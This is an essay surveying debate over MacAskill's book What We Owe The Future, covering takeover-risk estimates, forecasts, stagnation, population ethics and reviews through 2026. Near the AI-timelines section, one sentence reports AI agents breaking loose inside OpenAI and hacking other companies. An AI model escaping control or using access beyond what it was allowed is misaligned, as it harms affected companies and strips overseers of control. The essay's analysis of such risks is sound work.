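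The dispute matters because two people could disagree only moderately about each question and still end up twelve times apart. Subtracting ten percentage points from each of Lifland's answers cuts the result from 35 to about 16 percent. Six answers averaging about 84 percent produce his total, while six averaging about 56 percent produce MacAskill's 3 percent. Lifland admitted that with more thought he could settle anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. Carlsmith first estimated a 5 percent chance by 2070 and had raised his estimate above 10 percent by May 2022. Two of the report's reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, gave 65 percent and more than 77 percent.

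Even so, Lifland was 90 percent confident that 3 percent was too low. He meant that if a large group of sensible people and experts spent a thousand years thinking about the evidence available in 2022, they would probably settle on a higher number. A commenter pointed out that this is compatible with MacAskill's figure. Someone who thinks such a group has a 90 percent chance of settling near zero and a 10 percent chance of settling on 30 percent should also say 3 percent today.

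### What other forecasters thought

A reader of the review asked what Samotsvety, a forecasting group Lifland had helped to found, thought. The group published its answers on 9 September (Samotsvety 2022). Eleven members gave a combined 25 percent chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and an 81 percent chance of transformative AI by then, in both cases assuming that no other catastrophe came first. Lifland combined their answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Individual estimates for takeover ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent, and the lowest matched MacAskill's figure.

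These forecasters had good track records, but most had read Carlsmith's report and discussed it together over several weeks, so their estimates are not independent of Lifland's main source. Lifland also worried that the group leaned towards effective altruism. Among the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining the group, the estimate for takeover was lower, at 14 percent, but still nearly five times MacAskill's. Their estimate for transformative AI was higher than the whole group's, at 86 percent.

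Forecasters in another tournament were closer to MacAskill. Its superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on other questions, gave a 2.13 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, in forecasts that closed in October 2022. A takeover that killed fewer people would not count, so the two groups were answering somewhat different questions. But the difference is too large to come from wording alone, which suggests that even forecasters with good records disagreed about the risk.

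### MacAskill's reasons for optimism

A user in the launch-day thread had already asked MacAskill why he was relatively hopeful. In a brief reply, MacAskill said he expected AI itself, including language models, to help a lot with safety. He thought society was very cautious about new technology and that governments were happy to slow its introduction. He doubted that human-level AI was close, or that AI would go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability very quickly, and he said much of the risk lay in those two possibilities. He expected that society, given more time, would respond strongly as the danger became clearer. He also hadn't been convinced by the arguments that alignment is extremely hard.

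Lifland shared the first hope but didn't know how much to expect from it. He agreed with Soares about society's caution. Soares expected governments and companies to handle AI about as clumsily as they had handled COVID-19, and he also thought companies would convince themselves that a system was safe. MacAskill recommended a sceptical review of Carlsmith's report by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, but Lifland mostly found Carlsmith's answers to it more persuasive. MacAskill's reasons mainly concern alignment and disempowerment, the third and fifth steps in the table, and fairly optimistic estimates for both would greatly lower the total. He didn't attach numbers to his reasons, so it is hard to tell whether they justify a figure as low as 3 percent.

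The endnote's 3 percent for AI takeover is also hard to reconcile with MacAskill's reply to Scott Alexander, in which he said that the large majority of existential risk came from AI. If takeover were three-quarters of the total, the total would be 4 percent. That would leave 1 percent for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and everything else, which is possible but low. The two statements are easier to reconcile if he was also counting value lock-in through well-behaved AI, which the 3 percent leaves out.

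His remark about war need not conflict with either statement. A war might drive governments to deploy dangerous AI, and the resulting catastrophe would then count as both a war risk and an AI risk. Lifland granted that the remark could be technically true if any tense rivalry between the United States and China counts as a cold war, but he thought it misled readers about how a takeover would most likely happen.

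### The fear of a bait-and-switch

Lifland's other complaint was that readers would not learn what most longtermists thought was urgent. He believed someone could finish the book without strongly preferring any of three goals: reducing the risk from AI, keeping technology advancing and speeding up clean energy. If that reader then had a career call with 80,000 Hours or joined a university group, they would find that most people there put AI first, many by a wide margin. Lifland predicted that about a quarter of people who came in this way would feel "bait-and-switched".

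He had experienced a mild version of this himself. He discovered effective altruism in 2018 through *Doing Good Better*, which his college class had to read, and was excited about saving lives by donating. At his first conference, the following summer, the amount of attention to AI surprised him, and he took about three more years to become convinced that it was reasonable. He thought a more direct introduction would have convinced him sooner, and that other promising people might have left.

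Lifland strongly preferred Ord's *The Precipice* for talented students who might go on to work on these problems, but only weakly preferred it for the general public. He thought Ord still underestimated the risk from AI but was more accurate than MacAskill, and Ord had put his estimates of the various risks in a table where readers could compare them. One commenter agreed about the bait-and-switch but disliked the emphasis on numbers, arguing that people had taken Ord's overall figure of one in six far more seriously than such a speculative guess deserved. Lifland wanted the movement to share more numbers while giving them less weight.

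In the comments, Lifland wrote that he was most worried about MacAskill "not being fully upfront about the implications of his own views". When another user took up the issue of honesty, Lifland clarified that he had no reason to doubt MacAskill's honesty and believed MacAskill had very likely been honest. He objected to the framing. The distinction is fair, since MacAskill did print the 3 percent figure. If MacAskill believed it, giving AI a modest place in the book fit his views better than the prominence Lifland wanted.

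MacAskill thanked Lifland for sending him a draft and called the review an excellent example of constructive criticism, but said he was too overloaded to answer it properly. He had already partly answered it in the launch-day thread. There he described the book he would have written for effective altruists, which would have said more about AI, and conceded that this book was less useful to them because it said so little about which actions mattered most. Most of its chapters, he said, were for readers who thought it crazy that anyone could improve the long-term future at all. Telling those readers what to do first would have taken several more books, including one on the risk from AI alone, and the advice might soon have gone out of date.

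Several commenters defended the gentler approach. One argued that public support would matter a great deal once transformative AI was close, because politicians would then have to decide whether to act on researchers' warnings. The commenter compared this to antibiotic resistance, which few people understand, though any policymaker who looks it up can find respectable scientists who worry about it. Another thought that a book about AI would have been less popular, and that the success of MacAskill's book made someone like the mathematician Terence Tao more likely to feel comfortable working on alignment. A third pointed out that if AI safety became an ordinary career, recruits would no longer need an unusual tolerance for strange ideas.

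Lifland doubted that more than about a quarter of the public had the time and the taste for philosophy to take up longtermism. He also thought that people able to follow the argument from future generations to AI could also notice that someone had led them there in two stages. He would have preferred more outreach to machine-learning academics, or a very good book on alignment. Still, he told MacAskill that a Yom Kippur sermon at his childhood synagogue had drawn on MacAskill's writing, and that this made him feel warmer towards the broad strategy.

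Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares devoted an entire bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to AI takeover. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that the book's admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that a congressman held it up in Congress. So a book can lead with takeover and still reach a wide audience. But by 2025 many readers had used capable AI themselves, and the same book might have sold far fewer copies in 2022.

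### Timing and risk in 2025 and 2026

The forecasts of 2022 now look much too slow. In July 2022, Lifland gave a 50 percent chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by around 2050. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting organisation where he now works, gives his later median dates. His median had moved up to 2038 by January 2024 and to 2031 by April 2025, when he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. By January 2026 it had moved later, to 2035, after the group revised its model.

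AI soon also progressed faster than the revised model's forecast. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median estimate of when programming would be automated from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed described in *AI 2027*.

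The biggest revision came on 10 November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

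MacAskill's endnote implied about a 33 percent chance of transformative AI over the whole century, slightly less than the lowest chance Lifland and his colleagues now give for work-automating AI within little more than a year. Their 2022 forecasts also look too low now. Lifland put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at only 10 to 15 percent, and Samotsvety put the chance of AI with a comparable economic effect within twenty years at 32 percent.

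MacAskill has since made AI the centre of his work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse, lists takeover first and value lock-in fourth among ten "grand challenges", the reverse of their order in his book. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo from late 2025, he wrote that AI had progressed much faster than most people anticipated. He still saw a reasonable chance that nobody would build better-than-human AI within ten years, which looks less likely after the progress of 2026.

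MacAskill's estimate of the danger has risen less than his attention to it. Replying to a critic's post, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, he put existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent, depending on the definition, and described himself as more optimistic than many about takeover. Faster timelines alone could account for the top of that range. His endnote implied a 9 percent risk once transformative AI arrives, so if its arrival is certain, 9 percent becomes his overall estimate.

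Others who take the danger seriously still give much higher estimates than he does. Lifland's *Forecasting thread* (2022), posted two weeks after his review, put the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI, a broader category than takeover, at about 50 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance of a narrower and worse outcome, smarter-than-human AI killing everyone, at about 50 percent as well.

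Some of MacAskill's remaining optimism depends on how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research by itself. In 2025, his best guess was that it would make three to five years of progress, at the pace of the time, in a single year. He put the chance of a much larger jump at 10 to 20 percent. The events of 2026 have tested his other reason for optimism, which was that society would be cautious. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, but that the company did not give even a partial public account until the end of that month. This is poor evidence of high safety standards, although early incidents like these might also provoke the strong response MacAskill expected.

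MacAskill and Lifland also disagree about what to do. MacAskill wrote in the book that he didn't know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, partly because it might prevent stagnation. In his 2025 comments he leaned towards thinking that faster progress then was mildly good. He argued that it would alert society sooner and could make the later, more dangerous phase more gradual, though he wanted the option of slowing that phase down. In November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align the AI researchers they were about to build, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

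## Stagnation, better futures and the value of future people

MacAskill thought stagnation was the most likely course for this century and gave it a 35 percent chance, in the same endnote where he gave AI takeover 3 percent. People can already build nuclear weapons and engineer pathogens but have no dependable defence against either. If technology stopped advancing at this point, each further century would bring another chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation.

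Lifland put the chance of stagnation at 5 percent. He and four other Samotsvety forecasters gave individual estimates between 1 and 10 percent, and their combined estimate was also 5 percent. He was 95 percent confident that MacAskill's estimate was too high.

They also disagreed about how long a stagnation would last. MacAskill asked readers to imagine someone who is 90 percent sure that it would last only a couple of centuries and gives the other 10 percent to ten thousand years. Taking a couple of centuries as 200 years, the expected length is:

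0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 180 + 1,000 = 1,180 years

The scenario given a 10 percent chance contributes 1,000 of those years, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that probability. Lifland put the chance that stagnation would last ten thousand years or more at less than 2 percent, and he estimated its expected length at 600 years.

Lifland concluded that MacAskill overestimated the extinction risk from stagnation about tenfold. MacAskill's probability of stagnation was seven times Lifland's, and Lifland counted MacAskill's expected length of stagnation as about one and a half times his own. The example's 1,180 years is nearly twice Lifland's 600, which would make the gap about fourteenfold. Lifland's earlier drafts had put the overestimate at 25-fold, but he came to think he had understated the book's evidence.

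### AI timelines and research productivity

Roughly half of the tenfold gap comes from AI. MacAskill's estimates implied a 67 percent chance of a century without transformative AI, and Lifland's implied 20 percent. Stagnation can happen only in a century without transformative AI, so MacAskill's 35 percent chance of stagnation implies about a 52 percent chance in that case (35 divided by 67), while Lifland's 5 percent implies 25 percent. The disagreement about AI therefore accounts for a factor of 3.4, the disagreement about the chance of stagnation without it accounts for a factor of 2.1, and the expected length of stagnation accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5. If Lifland had accepted MacAskill's AI timelines and changed nothing else, he would have put the chance of stagnation at about 17 percent.

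The factor of 2.1 depends largely on whether research is getting harder. MacAskill argued that it is, because people make the easy discoveries first. Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, whereas the Large Hadron Collider cost about $5 billion and involved thousands of people. MacAskill estimated that research effort had increased at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity grew no faster than before, so each unit of effort now achieves about a five-hundredth as much.

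Lifland accepted that research effort had grown 500-fold but distrusted GDP as a measure of the results. GDP barely counts search engines and other free services, and inventions take years to affect it. He found it plausible that the true pace of progress had risen 5- to 50-fold, in which case research has become only 10 to 100 times harder. New fields also bring new easy discoveries, as deep learning had recently done. MacAskill had anticipated part of this in another endnote, arguing that GDP missed even more progress before 1970, but Lifland wasn't convinced. He also expected that if growth faltered, some country would try human cloning or genetic enhancement to revive it.

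A stagnation lasts only until one society restarts growth. MacAskill feared that a single global culture or a world government might turn against science everywhere, that shrinking populations would make exceptions rarer, and that repeated catastrophes might undo each recovery. Lifland put the chance of the world staying that uniform for millennia below 5 percent. He thought that in a more varied world the few cultures with large families would come to dominate. He took repeated catastrophes more seriously, but preferred to address them with refuges and plans for rebuilding rather than faster progress.

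The numbers affect what longtermists should do. MacAskill wanted to keep technology advancing, while Lifland thought general technological progress was roughly neutral. MacAskill also wanted to leave easily mined coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a collapse could industrialise again. That coal would probably last for centuries, and Lifland was more than 90 percent sure that AI and other technology would make such planning pointless by the time it ran out.

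AI progress since 2022 supports Lifland's view. For example, if transformative AI now has a 95 percent chance of arriving this century, and the chance of stagnation without it is MacAskill's own 52 percent, the overall chance of stagnation is less than 3 percent.

### Survival or quality

In the same endnote, MacAskill explained why he cared about more than survival. He thought civilisation's continuation was good on average, but less than 1 percent as valuable as the best future people could feasibly achieve. He wrote that this was his biggest difference from Ord, who, by MacAskill's account, put the odds of coming close to the best future at about even if humanity avoids a major catastrophe over the next few centuries. Lifland tentatively put those odds at about 15 percent.

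To see why the difference matters, suppose there is a 10 percent risk of extinction, and treat each person's figure as the average value of a future in which humanity survives. This is a simplification for Ord and Lifland, who gave odds of reaching the best future. The gains below are in percentage points of the value of the best feasible future.

| Value of a surviving future | Gain from removing the whole extinction risk | Gain from making a surviving future one point better |
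|---|---|---|
| 1% (MacAskill's upper limit) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 15% (Lifland) | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 50% (Ord) | 5 | 0.9 |

Using MacAskill's figure, the small improvement in quality is worth nine times as much as removing the entire risk, while using Ord's, removing the risk is worth more than five times as much as the improvement. But on MacAskill's view an extra point would double the value of the future, and the table does not show whether anyone knows how to do that.

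MacAskill therefore preferred not to speak of existential risk. He separated trajectory changes from "civilisational safeguarding", which means helping civilisation last longer. In the book, he judges an action by multiplying how much better it makes things (significance), how long the improvement lasts (persistence) and how long the world would otherwise have gone without it (contingency).

One commenter on Lifland's review welcomed this, saying that longtermists had settled too quickly on existential risk as the main thing worth working on. Lifland replied that AI was probably the most important influence on the future whichever terms people used.

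### Piper's objection

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2022) reviewed the book that November in the first issue of the magazine Asterisk. She agreed with 99 percent of its worldview but thought that MacAskill's priorities were unusual even among longtermists and that he had not shown how anyone could act on them.

Effective altruists had learned that even simple charity is hard. In *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill had described the PlayPump, a water pump that was supposed to be driven by children playing on it, but broke easily and did little useful work. GiveWell had studied deworming pills for over a decade and was still very unsure how cost-effective they were. Changing a civilisation's values for thousands of years is much harder, and nobody can measure the result. Piper asked how many people had tried to shape the distant future and failed, or had founded institutions that later adopted quite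 different values. America's founders succeeded, but other governments founded with similar hopes soon collapsed, including several in France in the same period.

The book's main example is the campaign against slavery. MacAskill argued that abolition was not economically inevitable, and Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2022) repeats his evidence. Britain spent almost 2 percent of its national income on suppressing the slave trade from 1807 to 1867, and under the 1833 abolition act it paid slave owners compensation equal to 40 percent of a year's Treasury budget. Alexander agreed that the abolitionists ended slavery sooner, but doubted that it would otherwise have survived to 1950 or today. Piper thought slavery might have lasted decades or centuries longer without them, but said that freeing living people and their descendants justified the campaign without appeal to the distant future.

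Piper thought that changing today's values makes sense on longtermist grounds only if AI is about to lock them in. MacAskill thought people were more likely to give AI the wrong goals than to fail to control its goals at all. Piper and most longtermists who worked on AI expected the reverse. If they were right, better human values would not help much. Piper also found work to prevent extinction more concrete, since people can build better protective equipment, test wastewater for new pathogens and oppose nuclear proliferation.

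The most popular reply in the forum thread on Piper's review was a neutral summary, whose writer added that MacAskill seemed to have researched his recommendations less thoroughly than the rest of the book. Corentin Biteau welcomed the humility. FTX had collapsed two weeks earlier, and he thought a movement that had failed to foresee this should do more specific things than "changing values". William Kiely asked whether Piper meant a probability above 50 percent in writing that humanity was likely to make a fatal mistake. Nobody in this short thread defended MacAskill's emphasis.

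The best defence is that the importance of a change doesn't depend on how easy it is to achieve. If MacAskill's 1 percent is right, even a slim chance of a lasting improvement could be worth more than a dependable reduction in risk. But he needed to show that the chance was more than slim, and the book offers few specific projects. Alexander was disappointed by this and suggested campaigning against octopus farming. Companies had only just begun the practice, so campaigners might stop it before a powerful industry developed.

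### Whether adding happy people is good

Most of the value longtermists see in preventing extinction comes from people who would otherwise never exist. Many philosophers doubt that creating them would be good. According to the intuition of neutrality, it is good to make people happier, but adding a happy person to the world is morally neutral.

MacAskill argued against neutrality by imagining a child with an illness so painful that having the child would be wrong. If the illness were milder, at some point having the child would be neither good nor bad. Having a healthy child is better than that, so he concluded that it must be good. One of Alexander's readers objected that the comparison between the children applies only once somebody has decided to have one. The reader argued that losing a computer game may seem as good as visiting a museum, and winning is better than losing, but it doesn't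 follow that winning is better than visiting the museum. Alexander replied that if losing and visiting the museum were exactly equal, winning would have to be better than both.

In the launch-day thread, one user asked whether longtermists should therefore "shut up and multiply" by having three or more children and raising them to share their values. Another feared that the view made forced birth look good and abortion look like a crime. The strongest reply was that a thing can be good without anyone having a duty to do it, let alone a right to force it on others. For anyone who thinks an embryo has no moral status, abortion is also no different from any other decision not to have a child then. One woman wrote that she and many women she knew wanted children earlier than they could afford them, so society should reduce the cost to mothers. Others thought outreach would bring in more longtermists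 than having children would, for the same effort.

MacAskill called having children a deeply personal decision, but one that could do a lot of good. He wrote that the risk of stagnation alone made the long-term effect of having more children positive. This argument does not depend on whether new happy lives are good in themselves, but it is considerably weaker if Lifland's 5 percent estimate is right.

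Alexander objected to where the reasoning leads. In his version, World A has 5 billion people at happiness 100, on a scale where 0 means not caring whether one lives or dies. World B adds 5 billion more people at 80 without harming anyone. World C has the same 10 billion people, all at 95, so it is more equal and happier on average than B. Each step looks like an improvement, but repeating them leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Alexander ended with a trillion people at 0.01, though on his scale it would take 50 trillion to match World A's total happiness.

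Alexander compared the argument to a mugging and refused to leave World A. He first proposed that adding people with good but below-average lives was neutral or slightly bad. A reader pointed out that somebody is always below average, so a society that followed this strictly would die out. Alexander then settled on a simpler rule, which forbids creating lives worse than nothing and does not cover other lives.

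MacAskill accepts something close to the total view, which ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, and he joined 28 other philosophers in a statement that the repugnant conclusion is not a sufficient reason to reject a theory. The best reply to Alexander came from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell in *Puzzles for Everyone*, which responded to a similar review by Setiya. Chappell argued that if new happy lives add nothing, then a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for people now alive could make up for human extinction. He added that the same puzzle arises within one life. An enormous number of barely pleasant moments might add up to more than a century of bliss, but nobody would avoid this conclusion by denying that extra happy years are worth having.

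A commenter replied that neutrality recommends an empty future only if nobody alive wants successors, but that most people do want them and build many things on the assumption that civilisation will continue. The rejoinder *Puzzles for Some* traces the difficulties to very formal theories of morality, whose assumptions people can reject. Another forum user showed in *The standard person-affecting view doesn’t solve the Repugnant Conclusion* that people who try to avoid that conclusion by counting only effects on particular individuals face it again after a small change to the thought experiment. Alexander avoids it by refusing to take the first step, but he admitted that he had no general theory to justify stopping there.

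### Plant's review

Michael Plant, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023) that MacAskill's book presents contested ideas as simple. He pointed out that MacAskill's three premises (future people count, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives better) do not make future people a key priority. The same premises hold for philosophers, yet "philosopherism" isn't a key priority. The obvious reply is that the future might hold quadrillions of people, far more than any plausible number of philosophers. But Plant is right that MacAskill never says how high a key priority ranks.

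Plant also raised the non-identity problem, arguing that most people of the far future are hypothetical, because their existence depends on what people do now, and that it is unclear whether anyone can harm or benefit them. Even small decisions change who meets whom and therefore who is born. A policy that leads to a happy Bob being born instead of a less happy Angela has not improved anybody's life.

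The best answer is a story from the forum, which Alexander retold. A hiker leaves a broken bottle on a path, returns ten years later and sees a child step on the glass. The hiker asks the child's age, hears "eight", and feels relieved, because the child did not exist when the bottle broke. Almost everyone finds this relief absurd. Plant could agree, since he thought people who will exist anyway should count. But a policy that makes the next century miserable still seems bad even if it also changes who is born.

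Neutrality weakens the case for preventing extinction more than the case for trajectory changes. On a neutral view, the happy lives that extinction would prevent are no loss, but it is much easier to believe that people who will exist anyway should have good lives.

Plant doubted trajectory changes for another reason. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, which he thought a generous assumption, 300 years is far short of the book's million-year view. He called longtermism "dangerously like altruism for megalomaniacs". MacAskill's best reply is that AI makes this century different, but Plant thought this was special pleading and noted that MacAskill had argued elsewhere against the idea that we live at a pivotal time. Rapid AI progress since then has made the reply stronger.

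### AI successors

In August 2022 the neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel attacked MacAskill's idea that AI systems would continue civilisation after a takeover. In his review, which a forum user shared as *Book Review: What We Owe The Future (Erik Hoel)*, he accused the movement's leaders of entertaining the idea that replacing humanity with a larger number of AIs would be bad only if the wrong values got locked in.

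MacAskill claimed only that it was an open question how good the AI civilisation would be. Someone can believe this and still regard killing everyone alive as monstrous.

Matthew Barnett took the view furthest from Hoel's in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He argued that longtermists whose main aim for AI policy is to preserve human power are probably biased towards their own species, since future AIs might create as much moral value as humans or more. Barnett expected his position to stay unpopular among effective altruists. Hoel's objection is most persuasive to people who think loyalty to humanity needs no further justification, and an argument about total value will not convince them.

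### Better futures since 2025

In March 2025 the forum held an Existential Choices Debate Week. Users placed themselves on a scale according to whether they thought extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. The organisers defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so a takeover by AIs that carried on without us would not count. Hoel had objected to classifying such a takeover this way.

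MacAskill took part in the discussion, and later that year he set out his side at length in *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought. He argued that humanity is closer to securing its survival than to achieving a future anywhere near as good as it could be, so there is more to gain from improving the quality of the future. *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* (JKM, 2026) lists his three approaches: delaying events that might force civilisation onto one path, steering that path in a good direction, and helping people generally make better decisions.

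These proposals partly answer Piper. In 2022, MacAskill's examples mostly involved persuading whole societies. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, his late-2025 memo, recommends work on the character and welfare of AI systems, on AI's power to persuade, and on preventing a few people from using AI to concentrate power. An AI company can change how its systems behave within months, so researchers can at least see whether they have influenced that behavior. It is as uncertain as before whether the effects would last thousands of years.

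JKM goes further and questions whether human survival is good on average, because people might spread factory farming into space or create digital minds that suffer. The post calls for much more work on digital minds. 80,000 Hours leaves the topic off its list of core problems because it knows of fewer good opportunities to help, a reason similar to Piper's complaint about changing values. JKM replies that if so much is at stake, finding those opportunities should be an urgent priority.

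One reader, Nick Laing, was happy for longtermists to favour humans and suggested separate schools of thought for those who do and those who want complete impartiality. JKM found that disappointing and asked who could be impartial if effective altruists couldn't.
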